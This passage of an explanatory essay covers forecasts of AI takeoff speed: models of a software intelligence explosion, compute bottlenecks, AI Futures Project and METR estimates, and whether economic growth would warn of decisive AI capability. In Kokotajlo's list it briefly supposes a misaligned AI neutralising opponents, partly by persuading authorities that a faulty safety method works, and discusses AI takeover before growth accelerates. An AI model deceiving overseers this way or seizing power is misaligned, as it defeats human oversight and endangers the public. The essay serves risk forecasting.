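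ASI requires a lead of only about twice that gap. If ability rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in effective compute, about four years of progress would be enough. If software progress alone sped up eightfold and then accelerated no further, one year would bring four years of total progress. T from the automation of research to ASI would then be about a year, close to Davidson's earlier guess of less than a year from AGI to ASI. This conversion is very rough because Greenblatt's estimate concerns researchers, while ASI covers virtually all cognitive tasks.

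AI's research ability might improve much faster than its other abilities. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Progress could accelerate in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, while a shortage of data holds back messier work. The time to ASI could then be long despite an explosion in software. The time to decisive capability might still be short if AI could reach it without broad abilities.

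### Experiments need computing power

AI researchers need chips to run the experiments that show which ideas work. As discoveries become harder, each one takes more experiments. Once researchers are making the best possible use of a fixed stock of chips, adding more researchers may achieve very little.

Economists make this argument more precise with a formula in which research labour L and computing power K each equal 1 today:

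pace of progress = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ describes how easily labour can replace computing power. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows. With K fixed at 1, the pace can never exceed (½)^(1/ρ) times today's, however many researchers there are or however clever they become. Economists usually report the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − ρ).

| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Fastest possible software progress, relative to today |
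|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 times |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 0 | 1 | No limit |

Epoch AI cited an elasticity of 0.7 for American manufacturing and argued that one this low would end a software explosion before efficiency had improved even tenfold. Forethought's simulation has no such ceiling because it assumes that ρ is zero.

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson responds to the objection by arguing that estimates of ρ typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas an explosion would change it by several powers of ten. These estimates also measure the effect of having more workers, not more capable ones. In a survey, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be about six times as fast if every researcher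 at a company were as good as its best.

More efficient algorithms also let the same chips run more experiments. Sceptics can answer that only experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs are informative, and a fixed stock of chips can't run more of those. Davidson replies that the biggest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips. The world can therefore run fewer experiments of that size than it could ten years ago, yet algorithms have kept improving.

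Davidson thinks ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, partly because a maximum speed-up below 10 seems implausible given everything that abundant researchers could do. In that range, computing power would make little difference until research labour had grown by a factor of about 100,000. Davidson estimates a 10% to 40% chance that effective compute would grow by at least a factor of 100,000 within a year without more hardware. At recent rates, that much growth would take about five years.

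Direct evidence on AI research has not settled whether labour can replace computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, finds that it readily can in one model of AI research. In another model, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, the elasticity of substitution between the two is about zero, so extra labour is nearly useless without extra chips. The data were too limited to show which model is right.

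Better algorithms may also need larger machines to be of much use. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations, and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) attributes a factor of 2,700 to changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training, and a factor of only 2.6 to changes whose benefit does not.

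This evidence is harder for Davidson to answer because it concerns the size of the machines, not the number of experiments. If future algorithms also pay off mainly at larger scales, software progress would stall once the stock of chips stopped growing. Another explanation, from Cunningham and colleagues, is that researchers may have developed such algorithms because they expected larger machines. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers might look for different algorithms.

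### Training runs take months

Developers train their most capable systems for months. If every generation of AI requires a full training run, progress can't speed up indefinitely unless the runs become shorter.

More efficient software makes shorter runs possible, but at a cost. Eth and Davidson give the example of a thirtyfold gain in training efficiency. A developer could use a factor of three to shorten the run and the remaining factor of ten to train a more capable system. If each run takes a fraction k of the time of the last, the total is again a finite sum:

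total training time = first run ÷ (1 − k)

If the first run takes two months, the total is 8 months when k is 0.75 and 20 months when k is 0.9. Eth and Davidson therefore expect retraining to delay an explosion, not prevent it. Davidson estimates from a separate toy model that retraining would multiply the time from full automation of AI research to superhuman AI by one to three.

Retraining hardly changes the simulation's results. When Forethought requires training time to halve whenever the pace of software progress doubles, the chance of three years of progress happening in one remains about 57%. This is partly because the simulation already allows for retraining in its initial speed-up, and in most simulation runs the pace doesn't double many times afterwards. But the result depends on developers being able to keep shortening training runs. If the minimum useful length were even a few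 weeks, it would limit how fast new generations could arrive.

This kind of delay would help an economic warning arrive in time, since it lengthens T without necessarily delaying the effects of AI that companies already use. But some improvements, such as better tools or instructions for an existing model, don't need a long training run.

### How well can r be measured?

Eth and Davidson think r would be between 1 and 4 if computing power kept growing, and between 0.5 and 2 if it did not. They put the chance of a software intelligence explosion with fixed hardware at 30% to 60%, assuming people don't intervene to prevent it. Even the best data behind these estimates are indirect. Epoch AI estimates r at 1.4 for image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4, but it measures research effort by the number of people publishing papers. Its central estimates in other fields run from 0.8 for computer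 chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

Two studies from autumn 2026 use newer data from AI companies. Tadepalli estimates r by dividing the growth rate of AI efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. In the baseline, efficiency improves about 2.5-fold a year and staff numbers grow about 2.4-fold. Dividing the natural logarithms of these figures (0.92 ÷ 0.86) gives an r of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

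By the doubling formula, if r were constant and the first doubling took a month, ten doublings would take less than three months at the top of that interval and about 300 years at the bottom.

Much of the uncertainty comes from how efficiency is measured. The falling price of running AI at a fixed level of performance implies an r of about 1.4, using Tadepalli's figure for staff growth. The fall in computation needed to train language models implies about 1.2. Counting only the gains that Gundlach and colleagues found to be independent of scale gives about 0.1, in which case progress would slow sharply.

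Tadepalli also drops the assumption that AI has already automated all AI research. An explosion then requires AI both to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough and to become more efficient at the tasks it already does. Tadepalli measures the first by the length of software tasks that AI can complete, and estimates that each time this length doubles, AI can take over about 60% of the remaining human work. Automation would be fast enough in 85% of the simulations, but efficiency would improve fast enough in only 56%.

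Both conditions hold in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the data are poor and the model leaves out computing power for experiments. The model also leaves out explosive growth from AI with better research judgement than any person, which is central to the AI Futures Project's forecasts.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself while people still do much of the research. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both tripled each year, which gives a return to research of 1. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. They estimate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive.

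The actual gain appears to be smaller. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. In a company survey, Anthropic's engineers said a more recent Claude model made them about four times as productive. Even if that were accurate, and AI had made no difference to their productivity in February 2025, the gain would be only 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but also that the gain per point has been rising. A feedback loop that is too weak now could still become self-sustaining once AI does more of the research.

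The 15% threshold is uncertain because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that covers only the main phase of training. They also cite a 2026 estimate of tenfold a year, which counts every kind of software improvement. If that figure is right and the other inputs stay the same, the threshold falls to about 7%, and a gain of 9% per point would exceed it.

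## How long is takeoff in forecasts that combine coding, research judgement and computing power?

Forethought's simulation starts once AI can replace a company's researchers, and it holds the number of chips fixed. The AI Futures Project's model starts earlier, while people still write code, and lets the number of chips keep growing. It can therefore estimate how long takeoff lasts from the Automated Coder (AC) to superintelligence (ASI), including the period when human researchers still choose the experiments.

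### Three stages of automation

The AI Futures Model treats AI research as a cycle of experiments. Progress depends on how many experiments a company can run and on its research taste:

research effort = experiment throughput × research taste

growth rate of software efficiency ∝ research effort ÷ S^β

S is again the current efficiency of the software, and β has the same role here as φ does in GATE. Better software and more chips raise effective compute, which makes AI better at both coding and research taste.

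The first stage lasts until AC. In the original version of December 2025, the forecasters estimated when AC would arrive using time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes successfully half the time. The forecasters guessed what horizon an AC would have and extrapolated the trend to find when models would reach it. They allowed for slower growth in chips and staff, and for AI's own help with the research. They also expect the trend to curve upwards eventually, because an AI that outperforms people at coding tasks of every length would have an unlimited horizon.

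Faster coding raises experiment throughput, but with diminishing returns. Having 100 times as many coders helps only about as much as making the existing coders ten times as fast, and even very fast coders have to wait for chips to run their experiments. The forecasters are very unsure how much these limits matter, and their 90% range for the speed-up from unlimited coding labour runs from 2 to about 200 times.

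The second stage runs from AC to the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). Its length depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's research taste is when AC arrives, and how fast that taste improves. In the original settings, one of the very best researchers gets 3.7 times as much out of each experiment as a median one. AI replaces the weakest researchers first, which barely raises the company's average taste. The average rises much faster once AI has better taste than most of the staff.

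In the third stage, from SAR to ASI, human researchers no longer contribute. Further gains in coding matter less and less because a shortage of chips limits experiments, so most of the acceleration has to come from better research taste. Some simulations go from SAR to ASI within months. In others, the acceleration stops before ASI, and the company needs more chips to get any further.

### When better taste is enough

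Research taste can partly make up for a shortage of chips, because researchers learn more from a well-chosen experiment than from a badly chosen one on the same machines. Progress could therefore accelerate even if coding stopped improving and the number of chips stopped growing. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity.

Let m be the number of times research taste doubles when effective compute doubles. If taste is the only thing improving, the time AI needs to double the speed of research changes by a constant factor with each doubling:

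b = 2^(β/m − 1)

This is the earlier formula for a software explosion, with m/β in place of r. Doublings get faster if m is larger than β, that is, if taste improves faster than discoveries become harder.

With the median settings of Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, β is 0.315 and m is 0.248. Doubling AI's taste then takes a 16-fold increase in effective compute. Each 16-fold increase needs about 2.4 times as much research effort as the last, but with doubled taste the company supplies that effort twice as fast. The next doubling therefore takes about 1.2 times as long (2.4 ÷ 2).

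So in the median case each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, but in 38% of the simulations each doubling is faster than the last. If the first doubling takes three months, five doublings take 22 months when b is 1.2, 15 months when it is 1, and about eight months when it is 0.7. Takeoffs in the model are somewhat faster than these figures imply, because new chips and better coding also speed up progress.

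The value of m is hard to establish. The forecasters estimated how quickly research taste improves from how quickly AI went from ordinary human performance to the best human performance on other measures. Research taste may not follow the same pattern, because it often takes months to find out whether a research direction was good.

### The durations of December 2025

Lifland published both the model's results and a personal forecast that allows for what the model leaves out.

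| Time from AC to ASI | Model with Lifland's settings | Lifland's own forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| 1 to 3 years | 17% | 30% |
| Over 3 years | 57% | 40% |

The chance of a takeoff in under three years is 43% in the model and 60% after adjustment. The median simulation takes about five years, while Lifland's own median estimate is about two.

Most of the adjustment moves probability from takeoffs of more than three years to takeoffs of one to three years. Lifland made it mainly because the model omits AI's help in designing chips, manufacturing them and running the rest of the economy. These effects take longer to arrive than better software, but a year might be enough for them to matter. Companies with abundant AI labour could also switch to research that needs fewer chips. Lifland thinks unknown mistakes in the model probably make its takeoffs too fast, but gives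 this less weight. Daniel Kokotajlo made a similar adjustment, and trusts the model less on how long takeoff will last than on when it will start.

In the model, an early takeoff also tends to be fast, partly because the same settings let AI speed up research both before and after full automation. This makes a timely warning from economic data less likely, since the takeoffs that leave the least time to prepare would also be the shortest. Kokotajlo doubts this connection because if AC arrived late, companies would have far more chips by then, and takeoff might be extremely fast.

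### The AI 2027 forecast

The group's earlier forecast, which accompanied the April 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, was shorter. In that scenario, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence within one year. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) gave a median of about a year from a superhuman coder to ASI. A superhuman coder is stronger than an AC. It has to match the company's best coder at 30 times the speed, while running in 30 times as many copies as the company has researchers.

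Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long each step would take if people did all the research with a fixed stock of chips. They then simulated how much AI would shorten that time.

| Step | Median time with people alone | AI's speed-up at the start and end of the step | Median time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to SAR | 4 years | 5 to 25 times | 4 months |
| SAR to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | 4 months |
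| Superintelligent AI researcher to ASI | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | 2 months |

The four years in the first row leave out a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a SAR. Four years of research would take about ten months with a constant fivefold speed-up and about two months with a constant 25-fold one. The speed-up grows during the step, so the result lies between the two. The three medians in the last column add up to less than a year. The median of the total is higher than their sum because each step has a small chance of taking very long.

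Kokotajlo and Lifland calculated the 19 years by assuming that ten years of human research would produce an AI as good as a median company researcher, and that five more would produce one as good as the best. Those five years would increase total research from 10 years to 15, a factor of 1.5. They defined the next gap as twice as large, so the total has to grow by a factor of 1.5 two more times, from 15 years to about 34, which takes 19 more years. If getting from the median to the best took ten years instead of five, the same calculation would give 60 years.

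The speed-ups are mostly informed guesses. For SAR, Kokotajlo and Lifland began with researchers who work 30 times as fast. They would have a thirtieth as many chips for each hour of their own time, which reduces the overall gain to about sevenfold. Kokotajlo and Lifland then raised the estimate because there would be more copies, all as good as the best researcher, and lowered it because identical copies share the same blind spots, arriving at about 26. Another method gave 417, which they set aside as implausibly high. A third gave 24, but it used answers from five researchers to what appears to be the same survey behind Forethought's simulation, so the two forecasts are not independent evidence for a fast takeoff.

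Assuming a superhuman coder appeared in March 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland gave an 80% range of June 2027 to some time after 2100 for the arrival of ASI.

The December 2025 model predicts a slower takeoff than *AI 2027*, mainly because the forecasters now expect research taste to improve less quickly. In *AI 2027*, each doubling of research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the last, and only 17% of the newer model's simulations speed up that sharply. But the newer model makes very long takeoffs less likely, because it includes growth in the number of chips. It gives a 38% chance that takeoff, measured from the arrival of a superhuman coder, is at least as fast as the *AI 2027* median.

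### Revisions during 2026

*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated in February that AI was advancing at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. At that pace, the takeoff that the scenario fits into 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July, Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised the estimate to about 75%. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028 because coding agents had improved faster than expected, but an earlier AC does not by itself make takeoff shorter.

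The August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), added the time developers need to train a new system with their latest algorithms, which the model had previously ignored. Explicitly simulating the training of the leading AI made takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. In Forethought's simulation, by contrast, retraining had made little difference.

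Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, added upper and lower limits on the time from AC to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. TED-AI is a lower bar than ASI.

- For each simulation, Halstead drew a maximum length of two years, five years, ten years or infinity, with equal chances. An eight-year takeoff therefore stays at eight years half the time, and otherwise falls to five or two. The maximum stands in for the automation of chip research, which the model leaves out.
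- In a quarter of the simulations, Halstead also set a minimum of six months, in case research contains steps that nobody can speed up or do in parallel. Even six months covers only two quarters of economic data.

The forecasters also changed their estimates of research taste after seeing early results from P-Zero Research, a new evaluation group. Lifland raised his estimate of the rate of improvement in AI's taste from 2.1 to 2.3, and of top researchers' advantage over median ones from 3.7 to 4 times. Kokotajlo's estimate of the rate was already 3. Putting these numbers into the formula for b, with everything else as in December, makes each doubling take about 7% longer than the last for Lifland and about 10% less time for Kokotajlo. Their estimates therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold for acceleration, although they use the same model and much the same evidence.

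All the forecasts since August assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, without governments slowing it down. This assumption suits the warning margin M, which measures how much time people would have before they act. But if anyone does slow development, takeoff will last longer than these forecasts predict.

The same revision added new ways to estimate when an AC will arrive, including one based on company revenue. The forecasters' preferred method extrapolates how much AI speeds up coders. Kokotajlo's median guess was that AI doubled coders' speed in August 2026, and that the speed-up multiplier minus 1 was doubling every five months. An AC would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up, so that quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

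The evidence for the starting value is poor. Anthropic's staff reported that their speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 times in seven months, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also cites a METR study that measured a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought its figures were too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

### How much has AI research already sped up?

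A later measurement persuaded the forecasters that the model had been too slow. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR worked with the company's internal data for eleven weeks. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Over the latest year, American labour productivity grew only at its long-run average rate.

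Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, perhaps because the index understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

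*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR guessed AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration, and METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But outsiders cannot check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

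In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted METR's estimate into a figure for overall AI progress, which they put at 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. If half of ordinary progress comes from software, as Forethought assumes, and AI speeds up only that half, software progress must be about 2.4 times as fast. That is about half the speed-up *AI 2027* expected from a superhuman coder.

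In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. All the forecasters now expect SAR to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They put the chance of TED-AI arriving before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. If it does, SAR and TED-AI will both have arrived between November 2026 and the end of 2027, so the forecasts imply at least a 35% to 65% chance that the step from SAR to TED-AI takes under 14 months. ASI would come after TED-AI.

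Lifland and colleagues applied METR's result by keeping only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. The median date for SAR in these runs is February 2027, or later if the runs must also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May. Simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

Filtering the simulations gives weaker evidence about T than about the date of SAR. The selected runs are unusual, and in this model the settings that make AI helpful early also tend to make the rest of takeoff fast. But the forecasters do not know why their model was wrong. If it underestimated only how much AI would help before AC, the early speed-up would be no reason to expect a faster third stage.

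### What the other measurements can tell us

METR's assessment is mainly evidence about the current speed-up from AI, and so about the pace at which takeoff would begin. It does not measure β or m, which determine whether progress keeps accelerating. Other measurements from late 2026 are relevant to different parts of the model.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updates METR's time horizons, which help to forecast when an AC will arrive. It reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months and a horizon of up to 27 hours for public models. In April, Kokotajlo's median guess was that an AC would need a one-year horizon at 80% reliability. A working year is about 2,000 hours, so getting there from 27 hours would take more than six doublings, or about 22 months at the present pace. It would take longer than that because the 27-hour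 figure is for 50% reliability, and horizons at 80% are shorter. On this method, a SAR in 2027 requires that the trend curves sharply upwards, that unreleased models are far ahead, or that the threshold for AC is lower.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing code for running models.

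These rates help estimate the share of research work that AI can do, but they do not measure it directly, because researchers choose what to hand over and much of their work takes longer than four hours. In the AI Futures Model, one kind of coding task is also a poor substitute for another, so the tasks at which agents still fail limit the benefit of those they do well. OpenAI's earlier *Research acceleration* (2026) had warned in September that overall progress would probably lag behind such measures, because research has many possible bottlenecks. The company still aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

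In the AI Futures Model, T depends heavily on research taste, but there is little direct evidence about research taste. Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert researchers on tasks with checkable answers. These results fit the filtered simulations, which typically assume that AI already had the taste of a median company researcher in September 2026.

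However, AI's taste may be weaker in research where nobody can quickly check the answer. Evaluators would also need to repeat such tests on successive models to estimate m, because a single model's result cannot show how quickly taste is improving.

### Why takeoff might still take many years

Forecasters who know about these measurements still disagree widely. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, largely accepts METR's findings but thinks people are revising their forecasts too quickly. AI academics gave much later dates in a 2023 survey cited by the AI Futures Project, which took place before any of these measurements existed. Their median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the automation of all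 occupations.

Takeoff can last many years only if something holds AI back after it has automated coding. Tadepalli argues that the obstacle could lie between SAR and TED-AI. In the AI Futures Model, TED-AI is a further milestone on the same path, so anything that speeds up AI research also brings general ability closer. People who expect a long takeoff usually reject this assumption. An AI could be excellent at AI research and still lack the data to learn other work, especially work whose quality is hard to judge. METR measured only the acceleration of AI research, so its findings are not evidence against a stall between SAR and TED-AI.

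Tadepalli thinks this obstacle is plausible but is not sure of it. Lifland made a related point in December 2025, giving a possible shortage of data as one reason for expecting AC later than the model's forecast. The model assumes that companies obtain better data at the same rate as better algorithms. That may be reasonable for programming, where a computer can test millions of attempts in a day, but it is harder to believe for running a business or a hospital, where an attempt may take months.

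Chips are another possible obstacle. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the explanation for Anthropic's progress, but companies also use chips for experiments, which Tadepalli considers a likely driver of the acceleration. If so, AI's own contribution is smaller than METR's 80%, and progress would slow once companies could no longer add chips so quickly. A similar slowdown can occur in the AI Futures Model, where a company can have AI that surpasses all its researchers and still wait years for the chips it needs to reach ASI if taste improves too slowly to make up for scarce experiments.

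## Would the economy change before, during or after takeoff?

Economic data would give warning of a long takeoff only if growth changed early enough during it. The timing depends on the deployment lag L, and forecasters disagree even about whether L is positive or negative.

### Christiano's case that growth comes first

In a 2018 essay, Paul Christiano argued that AI would transform the economy before it became overwhelmingly powerful. He reasoned that someone will probably build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent one, and that the earlier AI would already be very valuable. If it is worth raising a sum of money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth raising half as much to train one that could transform the world.

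This is the reasoning behind Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, which is whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, so in a world that passes the test, growth becomes extraordinary well before output doubles in a single year.

The post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* objects that AI could improve gradually but remain too small a part of the economy to noticeably affect output until the last moment. Christiano replied with a simple model in which AI is a perfect substitute for people, so total output is human output plus AI output. In this model, whether the world passes the test depends on how fast AI output grows. The table shows the results with human output held constant.

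| Yearly growth of AI output | AI output as a share of human output when the first one-year doubling begins | Growth of total output over the four years before that |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 200% | 2.9 times |
| 3 times | 100% | 2.0 times |
| 4 times | 50% | 1.5 times |
| 5 times | 33% | 1.3 times |

The boundary is close to a tripling each year. Christiano thought AI output was already growing faster than that, and raised his estimated chance of failing the test from 30% to 40–50%. Most of that probability was for worlds close to the boundary. Several things could still slow the growth of AI output, including a shortage of machinery and an end to the rapid rise in AI investment.

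Economic data could still give warning if the world fails the test. If AI output triples each year, total output grows by about 2%, 7%, 20% and 50% in the four years before the first one-year doubling. If AI output grows fivefold each year, the world fails the test, but total output still grows by 5% and then 25% in the last two years before that doubling. The faster path gives about a year less warning. The test does not cover the more important question of whether AI reaches decisive capability before those years.

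### Kokotajlo's reply

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) argues that the point of no return could easily come before growth speeds up. Anyone who expects the two to arrive together has to show that they depend on similar abilities and follow after similar delays. Kokotajlo lists ways in which they might come apart:

- The skills needed to win in politics or war may be easier to develop than those needed to speed up the whole economy, and may take effect sooner. Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.
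- A misaligned AI, meaning one with aims its makers did not intend, may only need to neutralise its opponents. If the people worried about it are a small group, it could do so by persuading the authorities that a faulty safety method works.
- Rival powers may keep their best AI for themselves, so that it never reaches the market.
- AI may make it easy to cause a catastrophe before it makes anyone much richer.
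- Research tools may improve so quickly that, by the time one generation has raised growth, a much more dangerous one exists.

A list like this shows that the order is uncertain, but not which order is more likely. Kokotajlo argues that with several scenarios, at least one is more likely to come true before growth accelerates. The same reasoning applies to the many ways AI could raise output early, such as cheaper programming or customer service. He calls the arguments inconclusive, though he thinks most of the risk from AI lies in worlds where the point of no return comes first.

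Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output did not pick up much until around 1850. People outside Europe who waited for world output to change would have waited far too long. The precedent supports the claim that power can shift without much growth, but it provides little evidence about AI's timing, because ships and guns did not automate the work of the economies that built them. Kokotajlo also warns against relying heavily on the analogy.

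Two of his hypothetical cases are more useful for judging Christiano's test. In one, firms take years to put new AI to work, while a later and more powerful AI needs much less time to neutralise its opponents. Economic growth jumps from 3% a year to 300%, with no period of 30% growth in between. The point of no return comes before the jump, so GDP gives no warning of it. People are still alarmed well in advance, because weaker AI is earning large profits and research is visibly accelerating.

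In the other case, a government takes over its country's major computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI is clever enough to neutralise its opponents but too expensive to transform the economy. Output later doubles over four years before it first doubles within one year, which meets Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, but only after the point of no return.

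### Where the two arguments depend on assumptions

Christiano assumes that an AI system's usefulness rises fairly smoothly with its ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky disputed this in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a discussion of the 2018 essay. He argued that chimpanzee brains have most of what human brains have, yet chimpanzees have had far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the world. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for being useful, whereas developers try to make every AI system as useful as they can. Events since 2021 favour Christiano on this point, because developers have sold each generation of AI in large quantities without waiting for one that can do everything.

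Even if AI is sold widely, it may not transform output quickly. Christiano expects the time needed to deploy AI to shrink as it improves, with an intermediate period in which deployment is neither slow nor instant. Kokotajlo reports that Christiano also expects much shorter product cycles, so that firms could deploy a system in the months or years before a substantially better one replaced it. Yudkowsky thinks law and bureaucracy limit how fast output can grow. Governments could already raise output greatly by allowing more migration and house-building, but they choose not to. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day helps little if most of the delay comes from trials and approvals. He therefore expects growth to stay near its trend until AI is powerful enough to ignore the rules, which would be too late for faster growth to serve as a useful warning.

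Regulation hinders the use of AI much less in programming than in medicine or construction. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore better at explaining why output might not double than why growth might not rise by one percentage point, and a one-point rise would be enough for a warning. Kokotajlo's argument requires AI to gain political or military influence faster than firms can adopt it. This is plausible if a government or the AI's own developer is using it, but less plausible if the AI has to win influence through the same slow institutions that hold back growth.

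### Use inside AI companies

AI companies can use a new system for months before selling it. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes two views of takeoff. In the faster one, ten million digital researchers improve AI inside a data centre for 3 to 12 months while daily life looks much as before, and the economy changes only afterwards.

Automating AI research would have only a tiny direct effect on productivity statistics. 80,000 Hours estimates that probably fewer than 10,000 people work on frontier AI research, out of billions of workers worldwide. Statisticians also generally value a company's in-house research at its cost, since nobody buys it. A discovery that makes AI ten times as useful therefore adds little to measured output until the company sells the result.

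Physical technology might not change much at this stage either. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra describes a fast view in which batteries, materials and robots hardly improve faster than usual while software improves explosively. On the slow view, AI has to automate the physical production of chips and machines before the feedback becomes strong, so people outside AI companies would see physical effects before AI fully automated science.

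Spending on data centres is an exception, because it adds to investment as soon as builders start work. It can raise GDP growth before AI has made anyone more productive. But such a boom mainly reflects investors' expectations, and it could happen even if those expectations were wrong.

### Reorganisation and the productivity J-curve

Most firms have to retrain workers and redesign how work gets done before they get the full benefit of a new general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing. Chad Syverson explains in the Economic Innovation Group's *Understanding AI and Productivity* (2026) how this produces a "productivity J-curve", an idea he developed with Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock.

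Suppose a firm has 100 employees who produce $10 million of output a year, and it assigns ten of them to reorganise its work around AI. Measured output falls to $9 million with the same hours worked, so measured productivity drops by 10%. If those ten employees were building an office, standard accounts would count it as output, but the accounts mostly leave out the new way of working, even though it is also valuable.

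Later, all 100 employees return to ordinary work and produce $11 million. Measured productivity is now 22% above its low point but only 10% above where it started. Measures that compare output with all inputs also overstate the improvement, because they don't count the new organisation as an input. Measured growth is therefore too low while firms are investing and too high once the investment pays off.

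Syverson and his co-authors found that, with earlier technologies, productivity could be understated for well over a decade. If AI follows the same pattern, weak productivity figures are poor evidence that it is having no effect. The figures would later overstate productivity, which would make the eventual rise easier to see, but it would come late.

AI might shorten the J-curve by doing some of the reorganising itself. 80,000 Hours suggests that digital workers could take over existing jobs without much reorganisation, and so spread faster than earlier technologies did. This applies best to AI that can do a whole job, which is also the kind most likely to arrive close to decisive capability. People still have to rearrange their work around weaker tools.

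### Tasks that stay scarce

The economist William Baumol observed that when some industries become much more productive, those that improve slowly take up a growing share of spending. A factory may come to produce ten times as many goods per worker, while a string quartet still needs four musicians for the same amount of time. As goods get cheaper, overall growth depends increasingly on the work that improves slowly.

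Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, build a model of growth around such "weak links". Production requires many tasks, and plenty of one is a poor substitute for another. Suppose AI supplies an unlimited amount of the tasks that account for a share s of costs, while everything else stays the same. Output then rises by a factor of at most

(1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks and is below 1. If σ is 0.5 and the automated tasks account for 2% of costs, output rises by only about 2%. It doubles when the share is 50%, rises tenfold at 90% and a hundredfold at 99%. Most of the gain comes when AI takes over the last few tasks. Workers could move to the remaining tasks and raise output further, but the same pattern would hold.

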